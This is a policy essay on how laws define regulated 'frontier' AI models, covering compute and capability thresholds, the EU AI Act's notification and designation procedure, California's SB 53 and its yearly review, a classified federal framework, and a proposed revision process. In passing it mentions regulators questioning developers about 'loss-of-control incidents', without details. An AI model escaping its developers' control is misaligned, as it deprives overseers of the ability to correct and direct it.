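Risk varies continuously, but a threshold has to put every model on one side or the other. A model trained with 1.01 × 10^26 operations is hardly more dangerous than one trained with 0.99 × 10^26, yet California imposes duties only for the first. The California Report treats thresholds as a compromise between the risk legislators worry about and what can be measured. It advises legislators to start from the purpose of the law. Revenue or staff numbers suit a law meant to spare start-ups, results on dangerous tasks suit one meant to prevent misuse,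 and the number of users suits one meant to limit disruption across society.

The group then compared measures by how early a developer can know the result, how hard it is to measure, and whether outsiders can check it. No single measure does well on all three. The group concluded that no single threshold metric is adequate for all AI systems, in a passage reproduced in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of California's bill. California's legislature has told the California Department of Technology to look for early, simple and verifiable tests when it reviews the law's definitions each year.

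The Institute's analysis covers five kinds of test.

| What the test looks at | Example | When the answer is available | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical inputs | Training compute, number of parameters, size or type of data | Before training | Only a proxy for ability, which is itself a proxy for risk |
| Capability | Scores on benchmarks | After training | Hard to measure objectively |
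| Risk | Likelihood and severity of harm | After testing, if at all | Even harder to measure |
| Familiarity | Whether regulators already understand such models | When the regulator decides | Needs a proxy or a decision on each model |
| Deployment | Number and type of users | After release | Too little information to work alone |

American chemicals law already uses familiarity as a test. A company needs a licence to make a "new chemical substance", meaning one that is not on the Environmental Protection Agency's list. A similar definition of "frontier model" would stop covering models as regulators came to understand them. That would suit a duty to investigate a model, but not a duty to guard it, because people can still misuse a model that is well understood.

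How widely a model is deployed matters much more for some harms than for others. If a chatbot gives bad medical advice to one user in 10,000, the number of people harmed grows with the number of users, whereas a biological attack needs only one user. A test based on the number of users would therefore be a reasonable way to find models that could cause widespread small harms, but a poor way to find those that could help a terrorist.

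### Statutory and regulatory definitions

A legislature can write the definition into a statute or let an agency write it in a regulation. An agency can employ specialists and go into more detail, and it can usually amend its rules more easily. A statute has more democratic authority and is harder to overturn in court. For many laws, the legislature writes a general definition and an agency writes a detailed one.

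President Biden's 2023 executive order had this structure, although no legislature passed it. It described dual-use foundation models in words, as broadly trained models with high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security. It also required the Department of Commerce to set technical conditions for reporting and update them regularly. Until the department did so, the threshold of 10^26 operations applied.

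An agency's definition has to fit the statute behind it, and *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* uses a case about electric motors to show how a dispute might go. In 2010 the Department of Energy decided that "small electric motors", a term in an energy-efficiency statute, included motors of up to 3 horsepower. A manufacturers' association sued, arguing that motors between 1 and 3 horsepower were too powerful to count as small. The court found the statute ambiguous and the department's reading reasonable, so the law at the time required it to accept that reading.

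The Supreme Court ended that requirement in *Loper Bright* (2024). A federal judge now decides which reading of an ambiguous statute is better, and the agency's view counts only to the extent that it persuades the judge. Suppose Congress regulated every model likely to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024, and an agency announced that the equivalent for 2027 was 5 × 10^24. A developer could argue that the right figure was 2 × 10^25, and a judge with no background in machine learning might have to choose between the two.

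Congress can avoid this by explicitly delegating the definition to an agency. But if the statute only lets the agency update a compute figure, the agency may be unable to switch to another measure if compute stops being a useful one. A very broad delegation is also risky, because courts expect Congress to speak clearly when it gives an agency authority over a matter of great economic or political significance. The safest wording would name the term, state its purpose, and explicitly let the agency change both the number and what it measures.

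### The EU procedure

The EU's definition combines a description, a number and official decisions. Under *Article 51*, a general-purpose model has systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, judged with suitable technical tools and benchmarks, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. A model below that threshold still meets the definition if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models, even without a Commission decision.

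*Article 52* of the EU AI Act gives providers two weeks to notify the Commission that a model meets the compute or capability criteria for systemic risk, and that period can start before training ends. *Recital 112* justifies the early deadline on the grounds that developers allocate compute in advance, so they can predict whether a model will cross the 10^25 FLOP threshold. A provider that reaches the same capabilities with less compute may learn that its model qualifies only when it tests the finished model, and the Act does not say which tests to use or what score is enough.

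**Rebuttal.** The provider may argue in its notification that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. For example, a company using outdated methods might have spent 2 × 10^25 operations on a model that performs like a much smaller one. The provider has to substantiate its argument, and if the Commission is not convinced, the model remains classified as posing systemic risk. A provider that notifies before training ends has to rely on forecasts or on results from smaller versions. Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's answer.

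The Institute for Law & AI describes the EU's compute threshold as sufficient but not necessary for classification. "Sufficient" is slightly too strong, since a successful rebuttal exempts a model that meets the threshold.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a scientific panel of independent experts. It must consider the seven criteria in Annex XIII, which include the technical inputs listed in Prighter's *Annex XIII* (such as parameters, data and compute), test results, and the number of business and individual users. The annex does not assign weights to the criteria, so a developer cannot work out in advance whether the Commission will designate its model.

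Article 52 lets only providers of designated models ask for a reassessment. They can do so six months after designation if they have new, objective and detailed reasons. The article sets out no way for a provider whose rebuttal failed to try again, even if later tests show that its model is harmless. A small model that the Commission designated therefore has a clearer way out of the class than a large one that entered it automatically.

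The European Commission can change the 10^25 figure or add other thresholds, according to its answers to common questions. It does this by delegated act, a rule it makes under a power in the original law, and it can update the Annex XIII criteria the same way. These changes do not require a new law, but the European Parliament or the member states' governments can block a delegated act.

### What the EU had done by December 2026

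As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have announced any accepted rebuttals, designations or amendments. The evidence is clearest for the threshold, which is still 10^25.

The best evidence on designation is the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November, which mentions no alert and no designated model. The panel's experts, appointed in June, were still deciding what to work on first in areas such as evaluations, cyber risk and loss of control. They had already contributed questions to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, for its requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about recent loss-of-control incidents.

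Rebuttals are the hardest to check because providers send their arguments to the Commission, and those arguments may contain trade secrets. The Act requires the Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, but none appears to be public yet. Without one, outsiders cannot tell whether a model's provider made a successful rebuttal or never notified the Commission.

The AI Office seems to have its own view of which companies provide models with systemic risk. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August and asked those companies additional questions.

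It has extensive legal powers to investigate. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), it can demand access to a model's weights and tell the provider to switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do. Its investigations may be limited more by staffing than by its legal powers. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement was about to begin.

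The shortage of staff probably affects designations more than rebuttals. A company that wants to leave the class has an incentive to collect the evidence and bring it to the Commission. Nobody has the same incentive to report a dangerous model below the threshold, so the Commission or the panel must find it and build a case. The procedure is therefore likely to remove wrongly included models more readily than it adds wrongly excluded ones.

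### California's fixed figure

California's 10^26 threshold is in the statute, and only the legislature can change it. An earlier version of SB 53 let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the law covered. In September 2025, legislators removed that power and had the Department of Technology recommend changes instead. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists this among several changes that narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns. Another of those changes raised the revenue test for large developers from $100 million to $500 million.

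SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed, would have been more flexible. A state agency would have set the compute threshold from 2027, and the original 10^26 would have stayed in force until the agency adopted a rule.

The main argument for a fixed figure is certainty. A developer planning next year's training run can read the statute and know whether it applies. Any change to the figure has to pass both chambers in public and go to the governor, so no official can quietly extend the law to a new group of companies or exempt a favoured one. Courts also don't have to decide whether an agency exceeded its powers.

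Supporters of flexible definitions argue that AI changes faster than most legislatures act. This speed also weakens the democratic case for a fixed numerical threshold, because as training becomes more efficient, models with dangerous abilities fall below the threshold even though no legislator voted to exempt them.

The power to amend a definition quickly helps only if the body that holds it is willing to use it. The Commission has that power but has not yet changed its figure, while California's legislators are considering a bill, AB 1, that would cut theirs to a tenth of its current level.

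### Four models under three tests

Suppose four companies offer these invented models in both Europe and California in December 2026:

- A firm with $20 billion in revenue trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, and it is level with the best in the world.
- Another company distils that model, using 6 × 10^24 operations in total, and gets nearly the same ability.
- A laboratory uses 10^24 operations to train a narrow biology model that can only design proteins.
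- A firm with $20 million in revenue trains a general model with 2 × 10^25 operations and publishes the weights.

The last column uses the relative test that Brundage and colleagues proposed for audits.

| Model | EU systemic-risk test | California frontier test | At most a year behind the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large firm's model, 3 × 10^26 | Covered, unless a rebuttal succeeds | Covered, with the strictest duties | Covered |
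| Distilled model, 6 × 10^24 | Open | Not covered | Covered |
| Narrow biology model, 10^24 | Probably not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Open-weight model, 2 × 10^25 | Covered, unless a rebuttal succeeds | Not covered | Open until someone tests it |

All three tests cover the large firm's model, but it would leave each class differently. In the EU, the firm would have to persuade the Commission that the model poses no systemic risk. Under the relative test, the firm would only have to wait until its rivals were more than a year ahead. In California, the model will stay in the class unless the statutory definition changes.

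**The distilled model** gets the most conflicting results. Its 6 × 10^24 operations are far below California's threshold. The relative test ignores operations and covers the model because it performs nearly as well as the leader. Under the EU's text, the answer is unclear. The model is below the threshold for the presumption, but it still qualifies if its capabilities "match or exceed" those of the most advanced models. It almost certainly matches some of them if that phrase means a group of ten, but it falls just short if the phrase means only the very best.

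If the distilled model matches the most advanced ones, its provider must notify the Commission within two weeks. Otherwise, the provider can wait to see whether the Commission designates the model. Even a conscientious company could finish its tests and still not know whether it has to notify the Commission.

**The biology model** is too narrow for California's test and the relative test, and the Commission can designate only general-purpose models. However, Annex XIII lists biological sequences among the types of input and output for the Commission to consider, so the drafters evidently thought some models that work with such data might deserve designation. A model that only designs proteins probably could not be designated, but one that also answers questions, writes code and plans experiments could.

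The 2023 American order would have covered the biology model, which used ten times the training compute set as the order's lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

**The open-weight model** is above the EU's threshold and below California's, so those two tests disagree only because their thresholds differ. The firm's small revenue affects neither result, since California considers revenue only above 10^26 operations and the EU doesn't consider it at all. Knowing that the model took 2 × 10^25 operations is little help in applying the relative test. Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 Claude models took less than 10^26 suggests that a very efficient developer might get close to the frontier with 2 × 10^25, but one using 2024 methods would probably be well behind.

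### What "and" and "or" do to the two errors

A definition covers more models if it joins its tests with "or" than if it joins them with "and". California's legislators tried both in SB 1047, according to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*. The May 2024 version covered a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or with enough compute that people could reasonably expect it to perform as well as a model trained with that many operations in 2024. The final version required both more than 10^26 operations and a training cost above $100 million.

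Under the "or" version, the effective threshold would have fallen as training became more efficient. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, then after two years 1.1 × 10^25 operations would achieve what originally took 10^26. The clause would then cover the open-weight model but probably not the distilled one. At a tenfold rate, the figure would be 10^24, and the clause would cover both. Since researchers disagree about the rate, developers of models between those figures could not be sure whether the law applied to them. The wording was also unclear about distillation, because it was based on the performance people could expect from a quantity of compute, and a distilled model performs better than its compute suggests.

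Under the "and" version, the effective threshold would instead have risen over time, even as the compute needed for a dangerous ability fell. The Institute for Law & AI calculated that a training run above 10^26 operations already cost more than $100 million, so the cost test made no difference at first. But if 10^26 operations cost exactly $100 million in 2024 and the price halved every 2.1 years, a developer could buy about 2 × 10^26 operations for that sum by late 2026, and about 4 × 10^26 by late 2028, without meeting the cost test.

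Invented numbers make the effect on errors easier to see. Suppose developers release 100 models, of which 10 warrant the duty. A compute test covers 7 of those 10 and 9 of the other 90. A capability test covers 8 of the 10 and 18 of the other 90. If the two tests' errors are unrelated, the averages are as follows.

| Rule | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models covered |
|---|---|---|
| Compute test alone | 3 | 9 |
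| Capability test alone | 2 | 18 |
| Compute or capability | 0.6 | 25.2 |
| Compute and capability | 4.4 | 1.8 |

Compared with using the compute test alone, joining the tests with "or" misses 2.4 fewer dangerous models but covers 16.2 more harmless ones. It is the better rule if missing a dangerous model is at least seven times as bad as covering a harmless one. That weighting is easier to accept when developers only have to send the state a short report than when they have to stop training until an auditor approves.

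It is also optimistic to assume that two tests will make unrelated mistakes. A compute threshold of 10^25 operations and a test of general ability would both miss the biology model, so joining them with "or" would not help. The 2023 order covered such models because its lower threshold depended on the type of training data. Legislators who add an "or" should choose a test that covers models the existing one misses.

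California's definition joins all its conditions with "and", so each extra condition, such as the revenue test for the strictest duties, can only make the class smaller. The EU also requires generality, but a model can then qualify through any one of the compute presumption, matching capabilities or designation, and its provider can argue for its exclusion. This rebuttal works like another "and" condition, because a model that exceeds the threshold stays in the class only if its provider fails to show that it is harmless.

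The EU's combination is better designed to reduce both errors, but it depends on officials having time to use it. It is also less predictable, because the capability route can impose duties on a developer that could not have known it was covered. A legislature could reduce this problem by having duties below the compute threshold start only when the regulator notifies the developer.

The choice between "and" and "or" should also depend on the duty. For reporting and basic testing, "or" makes more sense, because wrongly covering a harmless developer places little burden on it, and the test results can be used to correct the mistake. For audits and expensive safeguards, it is reasonable to require a second condition, as long as it concerns danger, unlike a revenue test.

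## Who sets the definition and how it is revised

Whichever tests a legislature chooses, somebody has to set the numbers, settle doubtful cases and change the definition when it stops working. Writers on AI policy often want this process to be inclusive, interdisciplinary and ongoing. These terms are more useful if outsiders can check whether a process meets them, because officials could otherwise claim all three after holding one public meeting, inviting a lawyer and an engineer, and promising to meet again.

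| Term | What an outsider can check | Main difficulty it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusive | Every group that bears the duty or the risk takes part, sees the same drafts for as long as the others do, and gets a published answer | Disagreement about values |
| Interdisciplinary | Someone qualified has made or reviewed each technical judgement in the definition | Poor measurement |
| Ongoing | The next review has a date and a responsible body, and someone with power to change the definition must respond | Change over time |

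Wider participation helps with questions of value, such as how many deaths make a catastrophe, because nobody is an expert on the right answer. It does not help with measurement. A virologist can judge whether a laboratory test resembles making a weapon, but people who have never grown a cell culture cannot improve the test by voting on it. Neither experts nor the public can fix an unclear category. If the legislature has not said whether the definition should cover the most advanced models or the most dangerous ones, a panel will spend its time arguing about that.

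Regular review matters most when a definition relies on a numerical threshold. Arnold and Bernardo expect most definitional criteria to need updating, but think discrete numerical thresholds are particularly likely to become obsolete.

### California's yearly review

SB 53 requires the California Department of Technology, which handles much of the state government's own computing, to recommend changes to the law's definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. According to the California Department of Technology, it must take five matters into account:

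1. similar thresholds in international standards and in federal law, guidance or regulations
2. input from stakeholders, including academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies
3. how far developers can tell, before they train or deploy a model, whether the law will cover them
4. how simple it is to work out whether the law covers a developer or a model
5. whether anyone other than the developer can verify the answer

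The last three favour training compute over tests of ability, because a developer can calculate compute early and cheaply. None of the five concerns whether the definition identifies dangerous models. The department must consider the purposes of the law, which include limiting catastrophic risk, but the statute also gives a specific aim for each definition. "Frontier model", for example, should apply to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". Because this aim is relative, a department that followed it closely could recommend a definition that no longer covers an older model, even if that model still gives real help with a weapon.

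The mandate is also limited to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The department isn't required to review "critical safety incident", the definition that probably kept the Hugging Face hack outside the reporting duty.

The department collected input through an online form open to anyone, with a section for each definition, and planned information sessions to explain the process. It would consider only answers that arrived before 1 June 2026. It may publish them all under the submitters' names but does not appear to have done so by early December, so the public does not know who replied or what they asked for. The department does not appear to have published its recommendations either. California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the state's register of required reports, showed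 no filing in August 2026. The entry lists a due date for every year until 2039, with a space for the filing date, so anyone can check whether the department files on time.

The form asked people not to send confidential or proprietary information. This is sensible because answers may become public, but it excludes much of the best evidence, such as developers' unpublished compute totals and test results. Without those figures, an academic can explain why 10^26 is a poor threshold but will struggle to propose a better one.

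The form also closed before the Hugging Face hack in July and Anthropic's disclosure in December about its training compute. The department can look at later events itself, but the people who answered in May could not comment on them. The deadline for the recommendations comes seven months after the form closed. If the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold a year, it falls almost fourfold in that time.

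The department's report cannot change the definition by itself, because only the legislature can amend the statute. If legislators acted on the first recommendations in 2027, the new definition would probably apply from January 2028, 19 months after the form closed. Legislators proposed AB 1, which would cut the threshold to 10^25, before the department made its recommendations.

The vetoed bill SB 1047 would have given the review more force. According to the California Legislature's summary, a nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have had to approve a state agency's yearly updates to the definition before they took effect. The bill reserved seats for the AI industry, the open-source community, academics, and specialists in weapons, cybersecurity and AI safety, but none for the general public.

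### Who advises California

Governor Newsom named four outside experts who advised on the state review he published in November 2026: Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer who led products at Google and Twitter; Gillian Hadfield, who studies AI alignment and the design of legal systems; Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office; and Rob Reich, who studies the governance of science and technology. The state's Government Operations Agency wrote the review after consulting them and the Office of Emergency Services.

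The group was strong on law, government and the social effects of technology. Judging by the governor's descriptions, it had no specialist in biological weapons or computer security, no current employee of a frontier developer and nobody from the open-source community. Those gaps matter less for proposing a shutdown power than for setting a capability threshold. The group's main recommendations do not include a new definition of "frontier model".

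The governor's order also told agencies to speed up work on two recently signed laws that could help with definitions. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess the safety of AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. If such auditors could inspect training records in confidence, the department could recommend a definition that outsiders can verify without companies having to publish trade secrets.

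In the same month, the Carnegie Endowment, a policy research institute, published *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a long guide to carrying out SB 53. The guide treats the choice of which companies to cover as one of the early decisions that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. Its title comes from an approach set out by Bommasani and colleagues in 2025. Under this approach, the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices, because they have most of the expertise, and gives public bodies the power to check what the companies report. On this view, SB 53 is partly a way to gather evidence for later laws. If the definition covers too few developers, the state neither guards against the models it missed nor learns anything about them.

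Most of the guide's 13 authors worked at research institutes or universities when they wrote it, but some have since moved. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who also helped lead the 2025 California report, is now at Anthropic. Michael Chen works for the state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under the law. Dean Ball, who advised the authors and co-wrote the proposal to regulate companies instead of models, is at OpenAI. These moves show how small the pool of specialists is. If the state barred advisers with any past or future tie to a developer, it would have few people to ask. Carnegie lists the moves openly, and they do not show that anyone's advice was biased.

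### A classified threshold and a proposed public one

The federal government uses a much more closed process to define its own category. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June 2026, lets the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide when a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director bases this decision on classified tests of hacking ability and consults other officials, including the president's science adviser and the head of the federal cybersecurity agency. The order does not mention consulting anyone outside government about the threshold.

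Developers help design a voluntary framework under which they can ask whether a model still in development meets the threshold. They can also give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. A developer can therefore learn early whether its model meets the threshold without knowing the rule used to decide. The law firm Wilson Sonsini expects these decisions to work like a classified intelligence function, without the public rulemaking that a civilian agency might use.

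Breaking Defense (2026) points out that developers cannot opt out of the NSA's assessments and may not learn the results. It quotes Christopher Koopman, who runs the technology policy group Abundance Institute, as warning that "Being labeled a 'covered frontier model' isn't voluntary at all."

Officials finished the framework on 1 August and showed it to a selected group of technology companies. Stan (2026) writes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that smaller and open-source developers were largely absent from those discussions. More than 25 organisations from the political left and right then asked the White House to publish the framework. It was still secret on 13 October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know, among other things, which models it covers.

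The developers who were absent from the discussions may still have benefited. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, reported in August that the plan would exempt cheaper open models. If the final text kept that exemption, smaller developers have less to fear from the framework than the coalition's complaint suggests. But the exemption also affects anyone an open model might harm, and they had no part in the discussions either.

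Officials have good reason to keep the test questions secret, as with other capability tests. Secrecy is much harder to defend for what kind of ability the threshold measures, which companies saw the draft and what changes they requested. It also prevents California's reviewers from using the threshold as a point of comparison, although they are supposed to consider federal thresholds.

The Center for Data Innovation proposes a more open arrangement, in which Congress would direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department's standards institute, to write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly in consultation with the private sector. A single federal definition would help avoid the patchwork of state definitions that could otherwise emerge, a problem that Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* also raises.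 The proposal does well on expertise because the standards institute employs measurement experts.

It does less well on inclusion. "The private sector" could include small developers and the hospitals or banks that buy AI models, as well as the largest laboratories, but it leaves out academics, state governments, civil-society groups and the public. This matters mainly because the centre would have to decide how much hacking skill is too much, as well as find the best test for it, and companies that pay for compliance would be the only outsiders guaranteed a say. Congress could fix this by naming the missing groups.

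### How Europe wrote its code of practice

The EU used a far more open process to draft its code of practice for general-purpose models. The AI Act determines which models carry systemic risk, but the code's drafters had to decide which risks every signatory must assess. Thirteen independent experts led the work in four groups and published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025. Around 1,000 people from companies, universities, civil-society groups and governments took part. The final version appeared on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks late.

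Participants changed the text, though not always in the direction most of them wanted. Early drafts put large-scale discrimination among the risks that every signatory had to assess. The third draft moved it to a list of further risks for companies to consider. Civil-society groups objected, as did several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act. They argued that the drafters were making optional what legislators had meant to be binding.

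Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained that model providers had more access to the chairs than other participants did. The providers had their own workshops with the chairs, while most others sent written comments and asked questions at large online meetings. The workshops had a practical purpose, since only the providers could say whether a proposed test was feasible. Still, a process with 1,000 participants can fail the check for inclusion if 20 of them meet the chairs separately. Publishing a detailed record of the workshops would have answered much of the complaint. The large companies did not get everything they wanted, and Meta refused to sign the finished code.

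The Commission consulted for only about a month, in spring 2025, on which models are covered. The guidelines under consultation contain the one-third rule for modified models and the rules for counting compute. These rules are technical, so fewer people had much to say about them, but they determine who has to follow the code. A small company that modifies other firms' models therefore had more at stake in that month than in most of the ten months spent drafting the code.

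### The list of systemically important banks

Every year since 2011, the Financial Stability Board, an international body of finance ministries, central banks and regulators, has published a list of the banks whose failure could damage the world economy. There are usually about 30. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, whose members are central banks and bank supervisors, sets the method for scoring banks.

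The committee scores a bank on five equally weighted criteria: its size, its connections with other financial institutions, how hard its services would be to replace, its complexity and its business across borders. For each, it measures the bank's share of the total for a sample of the world's largest banks. A bank with shares of 2%, 1.5%, 1%, 1.8% and 1.2% would average 1.5%, or 150 basis points (hundredths of a percent). The cutoff is 130, so this bank would join the list and have to hold extra capital, starting at 1% of its risk-weighted assets and rising with its score. Supervisors can also add a bank that scores below the cutoff, but they should do so rarely and document why.

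Combining a published score with documented judgement would suit AI models. The score would let most companies work out their own position, and judgement would cover cases that the formula misses, much as the European Commission can designate a model below its compute threshold. The banks' duties also increase in steps, so a bank just over the line faces only a small increase. A new list comes out each year, while the committee reviews the method behind it every few years. An AI regulator could likewise update its list of covered models often and its criteria less often.

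Researchers have found that at the end of the year, when supervisors take their measurements, some banks shrink the business that counts towards their scores, then expand it again afterwards. If the bank above cut its share for complexity from 1.8% to 0.7% for that date, its score would fall to 128 and it would escape the list. In 2024 the committee proposed using averages over the year instead. A developer that reports compute under the most favourable reading of the rules is doing something similar.

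Much of the method for listing systemically important banks doesn't carry over to AI models. Banks already produce audited accounts, while nobody audits most claims about training compute. The bank list is also slow to take effect. The one published in November 2025 used figures from the end of 2024 and sets capital requirements from January 2027. Large banks change little in two years, but if the compute needed for a given AI ability falls tenfold a year, it falls a hundredfold in that time. A model with public weights also doesn't become less dangerous the way a bank does when it shrinks enough to leave the list.

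The scores are also relative, so a bank's score falls if its rivals grow. This makes sense for measuring how much of the financial system depends on a bank, but much less for judging whether an AI model can help make a weapon. The Basel Committee has no members from outside government. Although it publishes its proposals for comment, it is a better example of measurement and regular revision than of participation.

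### A workable process

No government yet runs a process with all the parts in the table below. The middle column lists existing practices that resemble each step, along with the SB 1047 board, which was only proposed. The right-hand column is a synthesis that goes beyond these examples.

| Step | Existing practice or proposal | Suggested addition |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | SB 53 names three definitions, five matters to weigh and a deadline | State which danger each duty is for, and include the definition of an incident |
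| Membership | SB 1047's nine-member board | Seats for the public, and no vote for people paid by a developer |
| Evidence | California's public form; protected access to models under the federal order | A confidential channel alongside the public one |
| Trial of draft criteria | Bommasani and colleagues' use of historical analysis and simulation | Apply every draft to known models and past incidents |
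| Reasons and dissents | The Basel Committee's published method; California's option to publish responses | Answer the main objections and publish minority opinions |
| Fixed review dates | California's yearly recommendations | A deadline for the legislature or agency to accept or reject them |
| Early revision | Anthropic's extra risk analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model | Triggers announced in advance, with a notice period for developers |

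The legislature should write the mandate, because choosing a duty's purpose is a political decision. The mandate might call for two definitions, a relative one for early testing and a danger-based one for safeguards, and leave the numerical thresholds to a panel. The panel needs people who understand machine learning, biological weapons, computer security, statistics and law, as well as people with no expertise in these fields.

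Lay members can help decide how many harmless models the state should regulate to catch one dangerous one. The usual objection is that they cannot follow the technical material, which is a fair reason not to ask them how to count the operations in a mixture of experts, but a poor one for excluding them from this decision. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly, which began work in 2016, brought together 99 randomly chosen citizens, chaired by a judge, to consider the country's ban on abortion. They heard from doctors and lawyers over several months before voting on recommendations. They could weigh the doctors' evidence without medical degrees, though a question about abortion is easier to grasp than one about training compute.

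Software might help with the technical part. *AI-Voyager* (2026) describes a system for citizens who want to contest or shape AI rules, in which AI models comment on particular provisions in the role of specialists, such as an AI developer. The designers instruct the system not to treat a specialist's view as irrelevant just because a question contains no AI terms, and to explain technical terms briefly. A panel should be careful with such tools because the companies whose duties it is discussing may have built the underlying models, so human advisers with opposing views are a safer main source.

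Developers have to supply much of the evidence for setting and revising the definition, which gives them influence even when everyone acts in good faith. They can choose which results to show, and an official who depends on their cooperation may hesitate to annoy them. They also lobby. The California Chamber of Commerce and several technology trade groups opposed an earlier version of SB 53 unless legislators amended it, according to a State Assembly analysis. A committee added the revenue test to spare start-ups. Developers' interests also differ, as Anthropic's support for a lower compute threshold suggests.

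Companies should be able to give evidence and comment on drafts, but not vote. If they were excluded, the panel would have to guess about models that only they can examine. If a company wants the panel to rely on a confidential figure, an auditor should be able to check it, and the panel should publish a summary of what the figure changed. Records of private meetings would also help outsiders see why a definition changed. Californians can at least trace how SB 53's definition narrowed, because its amendments went through public committees with written reasons, but nobody outside the White House discussions can do the same for the federal framework.

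**Trial.** Before adopting a definition, the panel can check which models and incidents it would have covered. Even a small trial is revealing.

| Case | Threshold of 10^26 | Threshold of 10^25 | What the panel would learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3, about 4.6 × 10^26 | Covered | Covered | The thresholds agree about very large models |
| Llama 3.1 405B, about 4 × 10^25 | Not covered | Covered | It must decide whether a large open model from 2024 still warrants the duty |
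| Claude models below 10^26 that advanced the frontier in 2026 | Not covered | Unknown without Anthropic's totals | The higher threshold misses leading models |
| OpenAI's models in the Hugging Face hack | Unknown without OpenAI's totals | Unknown without OpenAI's totals | It needs confidential figures before it can judge |
| Drug-discovery system that proposed toxic molecules | Not covered | Not covered | A threshold limited to general-purpose models will miss it |

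Panel members should write down which cases they want to cover before they see the results, or they may persuade themselves to accept whatever their favoured definition covers. They should also hold back some cases for testing. For example, a panel could choose its criteria using models released up to the end of 2025 and then test them on models released in 2026. Criteria that work only on the cases used to write them will probably fail to cover the next unusual model.

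The panel should publish the trial with its recommendation, explain why it rejected the main alternatives, and let dissenting members explain why they disagree. If two members wanted 3 × 10^25 and the rest chose 10^25, legislators should know whether the split was over how fast efficiency is improving or how much burden to place on small companies. Next year's data may resolve a disagreement about efficiency but probably won't resolve one about burden, which the legislature should settle.

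A yearly review is too slow if the technology changes sharply between reviews, so the panel needs triggers that start one early. One trigger might be a serious incident involving a model outside the class. Another might be a model outside the class that matches the best ones inside it. The panel could also start a review when the compute needed to reach a given benchmark score falls to a third of what it was at the last revision. That would happen about every six months at the tenfold yearly rate, once a year at the threefold rate, and every 19 months at the twofold rate, so this trigger would make reviews more frequent only if progress sped up. The fall is hard to measure, as the wide range of current estimates shows, so the panel would have to name the benchmark and the method beforehand and replace the benchmark before models score near its maximum.

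Frequent revision can disrupt developers' work. They plan large training runs months ahead, and if the definition changes twice in that time, they may have to hire auditors or redesign their tests halfway through. Small companies have the fewest lawyers to follow the changes. A developer might reasonably prefer a poor but stable definition to a better one that changes often.

A notice period would remove much of this difficulty. If a new threshold applied only to training runs that start at least six months after its announcement, developers could rely on the rule in force when they began training. The exemption should cover planning and paperwork duties, but not safeguards against dangers found in testing. A model found to give real help with a biological weapon should not be released without safeguards, regardless of when its training began.

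A fixed number also gives developers less certainty than it seems to. California's 10^26 threshold has stayed the same since SB 53 passed, but developers there cannot know whether AB 1 will pass or in what form. Scheduled revisions under a published method would be easier to plan for than sudden legislation after an incident. At least one large developer, OpenAI, accepts the principle. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says that policy "can and should develop openly and repeatedly", with governments adopting safeguards now and strengthening them as capabilities grow. OpenAI has the resources to follow every revision, but a start-up with two lawyers may not. The regulator should therefore publish a short list of changes with each revision, and answer within a fixed period when a developer asks whether the new definition covers its planned model.
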